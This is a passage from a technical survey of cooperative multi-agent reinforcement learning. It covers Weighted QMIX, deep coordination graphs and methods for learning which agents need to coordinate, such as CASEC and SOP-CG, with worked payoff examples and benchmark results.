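Another way to repair QMIX is to keep its monotonic mixing network but weight its errors differently. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) gives the error on the best joint action a weight of 1 and the errors on all others a smaller weight α. In the three-action game with α = 0.1, the fit that assigns 8 to (A, A) and −5 to every other joint action has a weighted error of 41. Every monotonic fit that ranks another joint action first has a larger weighted error.

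In practice, the best joint action is unknown, so Weighted QMIX trains a second, unrestricted network to estimate the team's value. The learning target uses this network's estimate for the joint action that the monotonic network ranks highest in the next state. The optimistic version gives full weight to any joint action whose value the monotonic network underestimates, since it might be the best. The central version gives full weight to the joint action that the utilities currently rank highest and to any that appears better.

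Both versions solved a predator-prey task with a penalty of 2 on which QMIX and QPLEX failed. QPLEX can represent the required values but did not learn them. The weighted versions also did better than all the other methods on two of the easier SMAC maps when the agents explored for much longer than usual. On a harder map called *corridor*, only ordinary QMIX won any games. Changing the design of the unrestricted network greatly improved the weighted versions there, which suggests that this network was part of the problem.

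### Training without the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, remove the constraint on QMIX's weights. An unconstrained mixing network can fit the payoffs perfectly even if the agents' utilities favour the wrong actions, so IGM may fail. Hu and colleagues argue that training does not settle on such solutions when the agents mostly follow their own utilities while exploring. In their analysis of single-state games, these solutions are unstable, and small changes to the utilities push the team towards a better joint action.

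The proof assumes that such a change can always lead to a better joint action. But in the three-action game, a team at (C, C) earns 5, and it earns 0 or −12 if either agent changes its action alone. In a similar example from Ding and colleagues, three agents earn 1.2 if they all play action 1 and 2 if they all play action 0, but they cannot improve on 1.2 unless more than one of them changes. The theorem therefore does not establish that the unconstrained method escapes every joint action of this kind.

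Despite this gap in the proof, the unconstrained network learned the payoffs in experiments on two three-action games and found the best joint action, worth 12, in both. QMIX chose joint actions worth 0 and 10, respectively. In the first game, no agent could improve on 0 by changing only its own action, so the method worked even where the assumption fails.

On three SMAC maps and three football tasks, the unconstrained method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of removing the constraint, because Hu and colleagues also added a reward for visiting unfamiliar states and changed the learning target. Without IGM, agents can no longer find the best next joint action from their utilities, so the target used the joint action they took. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) reports a smaller test in which relaxing IGM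 gave similar or slightly better results on three SMAC scenarios. It also notes that agents without IGM have to search for the best joint action when they act.

### Suboptimal stable points

Tao and colleagues explain why methods that can represent the right values still settle on the wrong joint action. In many of these methods, the training objective depends on the joint action with the highest current utilities. That joint action influences which data the agents collect and determines both the weights in the central version of weighted QMIX and the zero point of the advantages in QPLEX.

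The analysis treats training as a sequence of steps. Each step starts with one favoured joint action, minimises the resulting objective, and checks which joint action the new utilities favour. If the favourite has not changed, it is a stable point, and training can end there. The point is strongly stable if every lowest-error solution keeps the same favourite, and weakly stable if only some do. To guarantee success from any starting point, the best joint action must be strongly stable and all others must be unstable.

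None of the three main repairs examined meets this standard. QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points, even in a game where QMIX easily finds the optimum. In ResQ, a 2022 method that adds a correction to a monotonic function, the best joint action is the only stable point, but it is only weakly stable, so the agents can find it and then lose it. In weighted QMIX, there may be no value of α that makes the best joint action stable.

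A small example shows how weighted QMIX can fail. Suppose the team earns 3 whenever agent 1 plays B. If agent 1 plays A, the team earns 4 if agent 2 also plays A and 0 if it plays B. For agent 1 to prefer A, a monotonic network must assign (A, B) at least as high a value as (B, B). The best fit assigns 1.5 to both, with a weighted error of 4.5α. For agent 1 to prefer B, the network only has to assign (B, A) as high a value as (A, A), with an error below α. Agent 1 therefore learns to play B, however small α is. The proof in *Weighted QMIX* concerns the maximum of the mixed value. In the second fit, (A, A) and (B, A) tie for that maximum, but agent 1's own utility is higher for B.

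Tao and colleagues propose making the choice in several rounds. The first round works like QMIX. Each later round trains on the improvement over the previous round's joint action ā:

max( Q(a) − Q(ā), 0 )

In the three-action game, the agents choose (C, C), worth 5, in the first round. The second round's target is 3 for (A, A) and 0 for every other joint action. A monotonic network can represent this target exactly, so the agents switch to (A, A). They stop when a new round brings no improvement. Tao and colleagues prove that each round improves on the last until the team reaches the optimum, if the network finds the best monotonic fit, the estimates of Q are accurate, and the team explores by choosing whole joint actions at random with a small enough probability.

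Tests of the method with three rounds used randomly generated games in which the team earns a positive reward only if all the agents' choices match. With three agents and five actions, 5 of the 125 joint actions had a positive payoff. The new method always found the best of these five, while QMIX usually found the worst. With five agents and eight actions, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions did, and the new method often missed the optimum but still did better than the others. On the predator-prey task, all methods did well without a penalty. With a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned to avoid the prey and earned a reward of about zero, and the new method did best.

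The advantage was smaller on SMAC, although the new method was best or nearly best in six scenarios and QMIX in three. Tao and colleagues attribute QMIX's good results to SMAC's almost monotonic rewards. In one scenario, damage to enemies accounts for 750 of the maximum reward of 1,000, and one agent's action at a single step affects only its own share of the damage. High scores on SMAC are therefore weak evidence that a method can coordinate simultaneous choices.

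The additional rounds also require the agents to have information about the whole team when they act. From the second round on, each agent's utility network takes the team's previous joint action as input, and the stopping rule compares estimates of the team's value. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of multi-round communication, which VDN and QMIX were designed to avoid.

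## How does a deep coordination graph work?

A deep coordination graph (DCG) takes the utilities that VDN uses and adds payoff functions for pairs of agents. Neural networks compute both, and the agents then run max-plus to choose a joint action. Böhmer and colleagues introduced DCG in 2020 for problems with too many states to store in the tables that sparse cooperative Q-learning uses.

### Separate networks for separate pairs

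In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues had already replaced payoff tables with small neural networks, one for each group of agents. They used games in which six agents each act once. They trained the networks on the rewards of 100,000 random joint actions to predict each reward as a sum of local values.

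In one game, each of six agents picks one of two actions, and the team earns most when three agents pick each action. VDN's sum of utilities identified about five of the 20 best joint actions on average, while networks for all 15 pairs identified all 20. In another game, the team earns 6 if everyone plays action A, nothing if only some agents do, and 3 if nobody does. The pairwise networks ranked the best of the 729 joint actions first in every run. Neither VDN nor networks for all 20 groups of three did so in every run, so larger groups are not always better.

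The pairwise networks failed in a game where the team earns 6 if exactly one agent acts and nothing otherwise. They gave the highest value to nobody acting, as did every other factorised model in the comparison. A pairwise function can correctly rank one agent acting highest. For example, with a utility of 1 for each agent that acts and a payoff of −2 for each pair that acts together, the total is 1 if one agent acts and at most 0 otherwise. But the pairwise function with the smallest squared error over all 64 joint actions assigns a value of 3 when one agent acts and 5.6 when none do. Rewards are more common when few agents act, and the fitted function wrongly extends this trend to the case where no agent acts.

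Separate networks also need a lot of experience, because the network for agents 1 and 2 learns nothing from what agents 3 and 4 do together, and eight agents form 28 pairs. DCG shares one payoff network across all pairs. It also gives this network a summary of what the two agents have seen, which the 2019 networks did not need because their games had no state.

### From observations to a joint action

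As an example, a team of eight predators makes one decision, with six actions available to each predator. Each predator feeds its current observation, its previous action and a code for its identity into a recurrent network. The network updates a list of 64 numbers, hᵢ, which summarises the predator's history. The predators share the network's weights, but the identity code lets them behave differently.

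A linear layer turns hᵢ into six utilities, one for each action. Another linear layer takes the summaries of two connected agents, hᵢ and hⱼ, and outputs 36 payoffs, one for each pair of actions. Every agent uses the same utility layer and every pair the same payoff layer, so the complete architecture has only one layer more than VDN and fewer parameters than QMIX. If *f* is the utility function, *g* the payoff function, *n* the number of agents and |E| the number of edges, the value of a joint action is

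Q(h, a) = (1/n) Σ f(aᵢ | hᵢ) + (1/(2|E|)) Σ [ g(aᵢ, aⱼ | hᵢ, hⱼ) + g(aⱼ, aᵢ | hⱼ, hᵢ) ]

The first sum runs over the agents and the second over the edges. Without edges, only the average utility remains, which is VDN apart from the factor 1/n.

The payoff network evaluates each pair of agents twice because its output may depend on which agent comes first. Suppose it gives 2 with agent 1 first and 4 with agent 2 first. DCG uses the average, 3, so the numbering of the agents makes no difference. The two agents can still have different roles, since the payoff when agent 1 attacks and agent 2 waits can differ from the payoff when they swap actions.

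Dividing by the numbers of agents and edges keeps the value on a similar scale when the graph changes. Böhmer and colleagues hoped this would let a trained DCG work on new graphs, but they did not test it.

The predators run the anytime version of max-plus on these utilities and payoffs, normalising the messages and giving unavailable actions a value of −∞. They then carry out the best joint action found.

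The time this takes is of the order of

k m (n + m) |E|

where *k* is the number of message rounds and *m* the number of actions per agent. For the eight predators with an edge between every pair, the expression comes to 2,352 per round, compared with 1,679,616 joint actions. The *m*² part reflects the pairs of actions that an agent compares to compute a message, and the *mn* part reflects the addition of messages from up to *n* neighbours. If every pair shares an edge, |E| grows with *n*², so the whole expression eventually grows with *n*³. The published pseudocode saves most of the additions by keeping a running total for each agent and subtracting one message from it, which reduces the growth to *n*².

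### Low-rank payoffs

The payoff layer becomes large when agents have many actions. On a StarCraft map with eight enemies, each agent has 13 actions, so the layer needs 13 × 13 = 169 outputs. Each time step provides a reward for only one pair of actions per edge, so most outputs go long periods without direct correction. The recurrent network that feeds them keeps changing during those periods, which can make them inaccurate.

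A low-rank payoff function builds the table from shorter lists:

g(aᵢ, aⱼ | hᵢ, hⱼ) = Σ pᵣ(aᵢ | hᵢ, hⱼ) qᵣ(aⱼ | hᵢ, hⱼ)

The sum has K terms, where K is the rank. Each term multiplies a number for agent *i*'s action by a number for agent *j*'s action, so the network needs 2K × 13 outputs, which is 26 for rank 1 and 104 for rank 4. Each output now affects 13 entries of the table, so the agents correct it more often. Rank 13 can represent any table but needs 338 outputs, and the saving disappears at rank 7.

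Rank 1 is less restrictive than it seems, because the utilities can represent part of the value. For example, the two hunters earn 10 for a joint attack and lose 2 for a lone one. A payoff table that represents all of these values by itself has rank 2. But if each hunter has a utility of −2 for attacking, the payoff only has to be 14 for a joint attack and 0 otherwise, and a table with a single non-zero entry has rank 1. Without the averaging, the totals are 14 − 2 − 2 = 10 for a joint attack, −2 for a lone attack and 0 for no attack.

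### One training step

After each episode, the training algorithm draws 32 episodes from the most recent 500, always including the newest. For every time step in the sample, it calculates the Q-value of the joint action that the agents took. This requires no messages. The algorithm looks up one utility per agent and two payoffs per edge, one for each order of its two agents, then averages them with the formula above.

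Computing the learning target requires the best joint action in the next state. The current network finds this action with max-plus. The target network, which the algorithm refreshes every 200 episodes, then evaluates it. This division, called double Q-learning, makes training more stable.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to bring the Q-value closer to the target. The gradient passes from the Q-value back through the chosen utilities and payoffs to the shared recurrent network. It doesn't pass through the messages, because they only determine which joint action the target network evaluates, and the algorithm treats the target as a fixed number. Max-plus can still affect what the agents learn, because if it misses a good joint action in the next state, the target will usually be too low.

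All the local functions learn from the team's single error, so the agents do not need individual rewards as they do in sparse cooperative Q-learning. A single error is less detailed than individual rewards, but parameter sharing partly makes up for this. With eight agents and an edge between every pair, the shared payoff layer gets 28 examples from one time step, while a separate layer for each pair would get only one.

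A variant called DCG-S adds a bias, *v*(s), that depends on the true state of the environment:

Q(s, h, a) = Q(h, a) + v(s)

The bias can account for differences in value that the agents' histories do not reveal, for example when an enemy outside their view is nearly defeated. It adds the same amount to the value of every joint action, so it never changes which one is best. The agents can therefore discard it after training.

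### Hunting in pairs

Böhmer and colleagues tested DCG on a hunt in which eight predators chase eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each predator sees the 5 × 5 area around it and can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch an adjacent prey. If two predators next to a prey both try to catch it, the team earns 10, and the prey and both predators leave the grid. If a predator tries alone, the team receives a punishment. Since predators leave in pairs, the team can make at most four catches and earn 40.

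Without a punishment, VDN did as well as DCG with a complete graph, in which every pair of agents shares an edge. VDN became unreliable as the punishment rose and failed completely at 1.5 or more. At a punishment of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent learners all scored 0, while DCG with a complete graph learned a nearly optimal policy in every run. The failures are examples of relative overgeneralisation, which the payoff functions are meant to prevent.

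The exploration schedule probably contributed to the failures. The share of random actions fell from 100 to 5 per cent in the first 50,000 steps, and Tao and colleagues found that QMIX can learn a similar hunt with this punishment if exploration lasts longer. DCG's advantage is therefore partly that it learned from a short period of exploration.

QTRAN also learned the task but needed many more samples, because its value network depends on all eight actions at once. Two versions with pairwise payoffs but no parameter sharing were also slow. One gave every payoff layer a summary of all the agents' histories, and the other was DCG with separate parameters. Both can represent the values DCG learned, so in this task parameter sharing made as much practical difference as the payoffs. Low-rank payoffs, at every rank from 1 to 4, further and greatly reduced the number of samples DCG needed, with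 no significant loss in final reward.

The choice of graph also mattered. When the predators were connected in a line, a ring or a star, some runs found nearly optimal policies and others scored 0. A complete graph connects all 28 pairs of predators, while a ring connects only eight and a line or a star only seven. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, only unconnected pairs caught prey during early exploration. Those pairs have no payoff function to represent the reward, so the predators learn to avoid catching. Connected pairs then rarely try to catch prey together and never discover the reward either.

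If this explanation is right, fixing a sparse graph in advance is risky when any two agents may need to cooperate. Böhmer and colleagues recommend a complete graph when designers know little about the task. In their tests, a complete graph took hardly any more time than a sparse one, because a graphics processor can process all the edges in parallel. Separate robots that exchange messages over a network would not have this advantage.

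### Using what a teammate sees

In another version of the hunt, a predator can catch prey alone. At every step, the reward for a catch is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. An indicator in a random corner of the grid shows the current reward, but a predator can see it only from the nine cells closest to that corner.

Agents that do not communicate can at best find the indicator, herd the prey towards it and catch them there. QMIX, VDN, QTRAN and independent learners all performed at about this level or worse. With DCG, one predator can watch the indicator while the others hunt elsewhere. Each payoff depends on the histories of both agents, so the payoff between the watcher and a hunter can favour a catch when the indicator is positive and discourage it when it is negative.

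DCG with a complete graph came close to the best possible score. The line, ring and star graphs, in which fewer hunters share an edge with the watcher, scored lower but still beat every method without payoffs. Both versions without parameter sharing also scored lower than DCG. Low-rank payoffs made only a small difference here, and even rank 1 did slightly better than the full table.

As in the example of the two doors, the advantage comes from information that a better mixing network could not replace. The agent that computes a payoff must know the other agent's history or a summary of it, so DCG needs the agents to exchange more than max-plus messages.

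### Six StarCraft maps

The full payoff table performed poorly in StarCraft, so Böhmer and colleagues used a rank-1 approximation of it on six SMAC maps. DCG did about as well as VDN on almost all of them, and the state-dependent bias often helped both. DCG-S clearly beat QMIX on *MMM2*, one of the hardest maps, but QMIX did better on a map with only three agents.

On *MMM2*, VDN with the same bias did as well as DCG-S, so the result there does not show that payoffs are useful. The two differed on only one map, an easy one where seven units face 32 enemies. Böhmer and colleagues concluded that SMAC probably does not suffer from relative overgeneralisation. Tao and colleagues later argued that SMAC's rewards are almost monotonic, which agrees with this conclusion.

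The StarCraft results show that adding payoffs to VDN need not slow down learning, at least with parameter sharing and rank 1. But the payoffs brought little benefit for the extra communication they required. In the 2020 experiments, they clearly helped only when a sum of utilities led exploring agents away from cooperation or when an agent needed information that a teammate had. A designer can easily test for the first problem by training VDN with the same network and a long period of exploration. To test for the second, the designer can compare VDN with a version in which the agents share their observations.

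### DCG in later comparisons

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report less favourable results for DCG, but they use it as a baseline for their own methods, so its settings may not have been the best for each task. Ding and colleagues found it sensitive to such settings. In their simulation of nine traffic lights, DCG had difficulty converging when each light had data only from its own junction.

Ding and colleagues also tested DCG on *MMM2*, with ten runs per method. A complete graph did better than a sparse, hand-drawn one, but only matched a variant of QMIX that did worse than ordinary QMIX. They suggest that the sparse graph did worse because max-plus is less accurate with fewer edges. Kok and Vlassis found the opposite on random graphs, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Agents with no edge between them also lose access to each other's histories, which may have hurt the sparse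 version.

DCG did worst in *PACT* (Zhou, Schutz and colleagues, 2026), which studied problems where agents discover important facts only by acting. In one, travellers learn that a road is blocked when they reach it. In another, factory machines choose jobs, and some machines turn out to be broken. DCG used a complete graph, payoffs of rank 8 and four rounds of max-plus, and did worse than VDN on all three of the study's problems. On the smallest set of factory problems, DCG completed 15.1 per cent of the schedules, compared with 54.4 per cent for VDN and 100 per cent for the paper's new method. Both DCG's and VDN's rewards rose early in training and then fell.

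Zhou and colleagues argue that pairwise payoffs work poorly when many agents compete for the same resource. This limitation cannot explain why DCG did worse than VDN, since DCG can represent every value function that VDN can. The cause must be how DCG learned or maximised the payoffs. The agents in these problems also share all their observations, so DCG could not benefit from combining what two agents had seen.

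*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) includes a game to which the same distinction between representing a good policy and learning it applies. Six agents each receive a private number between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act, and loses 1 otherwise. DCG succeeded 45 per cent of the time, more than any other existing method in the comparison, and QMIX succeeded 23 per cent of the time. The paper's new method, which lets agents exchange learned information about their available actions, succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time.

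If every agent acts only when its own number exceeds a common threshold, the team can succeed at most 33 per cent of the time. This limit doesn't apply to DCG, whose payoffs depend on both agents' numbers. Pairwise functions can express a perfect policy. For example, each agent could get a utility of 3 plus its own number for acting, and each pair a payoff of −2 if both act. The total is then 3 plus the agent's number if one agent acts, 4 plus both numbers if two act, and 3 plus all three numbers if three act. It is therefore highest when exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. Either DCG did not find such functions, or max-plus failed to maximise them. Training fits the reward itself, which is not a sum of pairwise terms, so the agents may have made the same kind of error as in the game where only one should act.

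Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report results on a task where ten agents must spread out over ten landmarks. DCG covered about 19 to 22 per cent of the landmarks, more than QMIX and independent learners, but its agents collided the most.

*Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2025) keeps DCG's value function, with the same utilities and pairwise payoffs on a complete graph, but changes the information that goes into it. Before computing the utilities and payoffs, the agents combine their observations through several learned graphs, which can also carry information between two agents through a third. The paper reports better results than earlier graph-based methods on tasks that require close coordination. So even with a payoff for every pair of agents, it is still necessary to learn which agents' information matters to whom.

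## How can agents learn which of them need to coordinate?

A designer usually fixes the edges of a deep coordination graph in advance, often with one for every pair of agents. Agents can instead learn the edges by adding one when they learn from experience that two agents' choices depend on each other, dropping edges whose payoffs hardly vary, or picking a new graph at every step.

### Too few edges or too many

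In the ring of four agents, if the edge between agents 3 and 4 is left out and the other three payoff functions stay the same, the team chooses (0, 0, 0, 1). This is worth 10 in the full ring, while the best joint action is worth 13. If the agents instead learned those three functions without the edge, they could make up for much of the loss. The missing payoff is 2 or 4 when agent 4 plays 0 and nothing when it plays 1, so it depends mostly on agent 4's own action. Agents that learned from random joint actions would include this effect in the payoff between agents 2 and 4. The best fit on the remaining chain has its maximum at (1, 1, 1, 0), which is worth 13.

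An edge is therefore most useful when the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does. This is true of the two hunters, and missing edges probably explain why DCG sometimes failed at the hunt with a sparse graph.

Too many edges also cause problems. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, so one round of max-plus on a complete graph takes 210 messages, compared with 28 on a tree. The joint action also becomes less reliable. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* tested max-sum on complete graphs with random payoffs, three actions per agent and 2 to 18 agents, and it found the best joint action less often as the team grew, even with 100 rounds of messages. The payoff network also has to be accurate for every pair, including pairs that have nothing to coordinate. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why DCG does poorly when most agents are only loosely connected.

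It is hard to know beforehand which graph will be good enough. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that no current method can predict how accurately a given factorization will represent a problem. They compare the difficulty to that of predicting how well a linear regression will fit before running it.

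### Adding edges when the statistics support them

*Utile coordination* (Kok, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2005) describes an early approach that starts with no edges between agents. The agents begin as uncoordinated learners and keep statistics on the returns they can expect. When the statistics show a significant benefit from coordinating in some situation, the agents add a value rule that applies only in that situation. The agents' model stays small because it includes only the coordination that has proved useful.

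The test has to be statistical because returns are noisy. If two predators average 2 points more when they choose their actions together, the difference could easily be due to chance after five attempts, but probably not after 500. The threshold also has to be strict when there are many agents and situations. Testing 28 pairs in 100 situations at the usual 5 per cent level would add about 140 rules even if no coordination were needed.

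Kok and colleagues applied the method to a small illustrative problem and then to a large one in which two predators hunt a single prey. Two predators form only one pair, so the second problem tests whether agents can learn when to coordinate, but not with whom. The predators also start without coordination, and if they learn early to avoid a good joint action, they may never collect the statistics that would justify a coordination rule.

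### Keeping the edges whose payoffs vary

Context-aware sparse coordination graphs (CASEC), the method of Wang and colleagues, work in the opposite direction. The agents compute a payoff function for every pair, as in DCG, and then keep only the edges whose payoffs vary the most. The measure for agents *i* and *j* is

ζᵢⱼ = max over aᵢ of Var [ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

The variance is taken over agent *j*'s actions, with agent *i*'s action held fixed. If the variance is large, agent *i* cannot tell what its action is worth without knowing what agent *j* will do. The designer sets the share of edges to keep, and the agents run max-sum on the resulting graph. The payoffs depend on what the agents have observed, so the graph changes from step to step.

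The ring of four agents gives these values:

| Edge | Variance with the first agent's action fixed | Variance with the second agent's action fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1–3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2–4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3–4 | 4 | 1 |

If the agents score each edge by its larger value, they drop the edge between 2 and 4 and still find the best joint action. If they used only the second column, they would drop the edge between 3 and 4 instead.

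The high variance of edge 3–4 also shows a weakness of the measure, because it comes mostly from agent 4's own action, whose effect a utility function could represent without an edge. CASEC's training objective penalizes the variance of the payoffs, which should push such effects into the utilities. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the two agents' utilities from the payoff before calculating the variance, and this variant did about equally well.

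### Why a low-variance edge can go

As in bounded max-sum, removing one edge lowers the team's payoff by at most the difference between that edge's highest and lowest payoffs, provided that the agents maximise exactly and the other functions stay the same. A low variance keeps this difference small: with *k* actions per agent and a variance of at most *v* from each agent's side, it is at most 2√(2*kv*). For six actions and a variance of 0.01, the bound is about 0.7. The losses can add up when the agents remove many edges.

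Wang and colleagues give a different bound, on the probability that max-sum selects the same actions for agents *i* and *j* after the edge is removed. They state that this probability is greater than

(2/n) [ (m̄ − min m)(max m − m̄) / D² − 1 ]

where D = ζ + 2A² + 2√(A²(A² + ζ)). Here *m* is the message that agent *j* receives along the edge, m̄ is the average of its entries, and *n* is, in the proof, the number of actions. A measures how far the value of agent *i*'s action can fall below that of its best response. The bound rises as ζ falls, as long as the message stays the same.

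But the message changes. If ζ is zero, the payoff does not depend on agent *j*'s action, so all entries of the message are equal and the fraction is zero. The bound is then −2/n, which guarantees nothing when agent *j* needs the edge least. The bound also depends on the units of the reward. Dividing every payoff and utility by 100 changes no agent's choice but makes the fraction 10,000 times as large, so the bound on the probability can exceed 1. The formula therefore cannot be correct as stated, and the case for the variance rule rests on the simpler argument and on experiments.

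### Six coordination tasks

Wang and colleagues tested CASEC on a benchmark they call MACO (Multi-Agent Coordination), which adapts six classic problems:

- In *Aloha*, ten islands send radio messages that collide if neighbours transmit at the same time.
- In *Pursuit*, ten predators must catch prey in pairs.
- In *Hallway*, the members of each group must reach a goal simultaneously without seeing one another.
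- In *Sensor*, 15 sensors track three moving targets.
- In *Gather*, five agents must meet at the best of three places, which only those who start near it know.
- In *Disperse*, 12 agents must send enough workers to whichever hospital needs them.

The table shows the share of edges CASEC removed and the average final scores over eight runs. The complete, random and variance-based graphs all used the same penalty on variance. The last column is for edges chosen by attention, a learned score of how relevant one agent's observations are to another.

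| Task | Edges removed | Complete graph | Random edges | Variance rule | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 80% | 49.9 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 25.3 |
| Pursuit | 70% | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.83 | 4.75 |
| Hallway | 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sensor | 90% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 | 7.42 |
| Gather | 30% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Disperse | 60% | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.57 | 9.45 |

The variance rule did much better than both the complete graph and random edges only on *Sensor*. The complete graph scored zero there partly because of the penalty, but it reached only 7.38 with a different penalty. On *Pursuit*, *Hallway* and *Gather*, random edges came within 5 per cent of the variance rule, so high scores on those tasks are weak evidence that a method has found the right edges. On *Disperse*, attention did best.

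The results show more clearly that agents can often do without many of the edges. But Wang and colleagues found the percentages by trying different settings on each task, so a new task would need its own search. The percentages also count only max-sum messages. To decide which edges to keep, the agents must first compute the payoffs for every pair, which requires information about both agents' histories.

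*Sensor* rewards careful choice of partners because each scan loses a sensor 1 point and scanning a target alone earns nothing. Two sensors that scan the same target earn 3 points between them, a net gain of 1. Wang and colleagues varied the number of edges in the trained models. DCG's results did not change, so its payoffs had no influence on the sensors' choices. CASEC's results improved as it used more edges. The most important edges helped the sensors hit more targets, and further edges mainly prevented wasted scans.

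### A feedback loop in learning

Learning the graph and the payoffs together can be unstable. Poor payoff estimates produce a poor graph, and the resulting poor joint actions and learning targets make the estimates worse. CASEC slows this loop by choosing edges with the target network, which changes only periodically. For StarCraft, where agents have many actions, it also represents each action by a short list of numbers, learned by predicting the action's effects. Without these representations, learning diverged on one of the two maps tested.

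With action representations, CASEC did much better than DCG with low-rank payoffs. But when DCG used the same representations, it reached similar results after five million steps, so most of the final difference did not come from the sparse graph. It is also unclear what the edges contributed, because the payoff formula multiplies a list computed from the two agents' histories by the two action lists placed end to end, which gives one number for agent *i*'s action plus another for agent *j*'s. Such a payoff can use both agents' observations, but it cannot make the value of one agent's action depend on the other's action. The MACO experiments used ordinary payoff tables, which do not have this limitation.

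### A tree or a set of pairs at every step

CASEC's graphs can contain cycles, so max-sum may still choose a poor joint action. Self-organised polynomial-time coordination graphs (SOP-CG) avoid this by allowing only graphs on which the agents can find the highest-valued joint action exactly. In one version, each agent has an edge to at most one partner, and in the other, the edges form a tree. Twenty agents have 190 possible edges, of which the first version uses 10 and the second 19.

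The agents choose the graph as if it were another action. For each allowed graph *G*, the value of a joint action is the sum of all the utilities and the payoffs on the edges of *G*. The agents pick the graph and joint action with the highest value, and the learning target uses the same maximum in the next state:

r + γ max over G′ and a′ of Q(s′, a′; G′)

For pairs, the value of an edge is the best total the two agents can reach together, and a standard matching algorithm finds the best set of pairs in time proportional to *n*³. Trees have no such method, so the agents build a tree greedily, repeatedly adding the edge that most increases the team's best value without creating a cycle. In the ring of four, this again leaves out the edge between 2 and 4.

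Agents that choose the graph with the highest value tend to pick one whose value is overestimated, which makes them too optimistic. To counter this, SOP-CG corrects the value under whichever graph currently gives the sampled joint action the highest estimate, rather than under the graph the agents used. Without this change, learning sometimes collapsed on *Pursuit*.

The same rule affects how the agents must represent penalties. Suppose two robots in a hallway each have a utility of 1 for moving forward, and the edge between them has a payoff of −1,000 if both do. With the edge, the best value is 1, for one robot moving. Without it, the estimate is 2, for both moving, so the agents would leave out the edge and collide. They can avoid this by learning a utility of −499 for moving forward and a payoff of 500 if exactly one robot moves. With the edge, all four joint actions have the same values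 as before, but the edge now raises the best value from 0 to 1.

### What the restriction loses

A tree cannot contain all the edges of a ring, or all three edges between three agents that depend on one another. SOP-CG assumes that only a few dependencies matter at any one step, even if many matter over a whole episode. Agents without a direct edge can still influence each other through the rest of the tree.

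In *Aloha*, if each island interferes with those beside, above or below it, the true graph has 13 edges, and a tree can contain at most nine of them. With the true graph and max-sum, DCG's best performance was similar to SOP-CG's. It was better when an exhaustive search for the best joint action replaced max-sum. The restriction to trees therefore lost some reward, but approximate maximisation on the true graph lost about as much.

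SOP-CG did better than DCG and CASEC on three of the six MACO tasks. Its advantage was largest on *Sensor*, where it earned more than twice as much reward as the best alternative, and on a harder version of *Pursuit* with 20 predators. Pairs worked better than trees on *Pursuit*, where two predators are enough for a catch, but trees did much better on *Tag*, where ten agents must surround three faster opponents.

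Fixed sparse graphs also sometimes did well. A line of agents did much better than a complete graph on *Sensor*, because agents with consecutive numbers are mostly neighbouring sensors, and a star did much better on *Disperse*. Both did poorly on other tasks, while SOP-CG did well on all six. Choosing a graph at every step did not make training slower than with DCG. A million steps of *Pursuit* took 8.5 hours with DCG, 8 with SOP-CG using trees and 6 with SOP-CG using pairs.

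### Influence networks and language models

In *Influence Enhanced Sparse Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace fixed rules, such as CASEC's variance, with influence networks that learn to score how important it is for two agents to work together. The scores determine a sparse graph that changes over time. Recurrent payoff networks supply the input, so the scores can reflect earlier steps, and additional coefficients keep the team's value stable when the graph changes. Zhang and colleagues report faster learning and higher win rates on StarCraft and MACO, especially in complex scenarios. The recurrent payoffs could also have improved these results, so the gains alone do not show that the influence scores are correct.

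Some researchers still don't learn a graph. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues include every pair of agents, which gives 45 payoff functions for a team of ten, and use the same networks for every pair, as DCG does.

A language model can suggest a graph before the agents have any experience. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, turn each agent's observation into a short text at the start of an episode. A small language model reads the texts and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each pair, indicating how much the two agents need to coordinate. A graph neural network uses these numbers as weights, not payoffs, to mix the agents' observations, and QMIX then learns from the result.

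The experiments covered four simple tasks, with five runs per method. In *Push*, agents move a heavy object together. In *Speaker-Listener*, one agent knows the target and the other has to reach it. In *Reference*, each of two agents knows only the other's target. In *Adversary*, a team must reach a target while avoiding an opponent. Higher scores are better.

| Task | QMIX | DCG | Best language model | Weakest of five language models |
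|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −12.8 | −8.6 | −8.3 | −19.0 |
| Speaker-Listener | −18.6 | −21.2 | −16.9 | −20.8 |
| Reference | −29.9 | −28.2 | −34.4 | −45.1 |
| Adversary | 6.4 | 38.8 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

The best language model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gave the highest score on three tasks and came third on *Reference*. Its lead on *Push* and *Speaker-Listener* was within the variation between runs. The large gain on *Adversary* is hard to attribute to the graph, because all five language models scored about 60 there. The shared graph neural network may be responsible, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it with a random or complete graph. On *Push*, by contrast, scores ranged from −8.3 to −19.0 when only the language model changed, so the suggested weights seem to matter.

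*Speaker-Listener* and *Reference* have only two agents, so each agent has only one possible partner. The weight of the edge between them may not matter much, because the method divides each row of weights by its total. If the language model gives an agent no weight for coordinating with itself, any positive weight for its partner becomes 1.

### Do the learned edges match the true dependencies?

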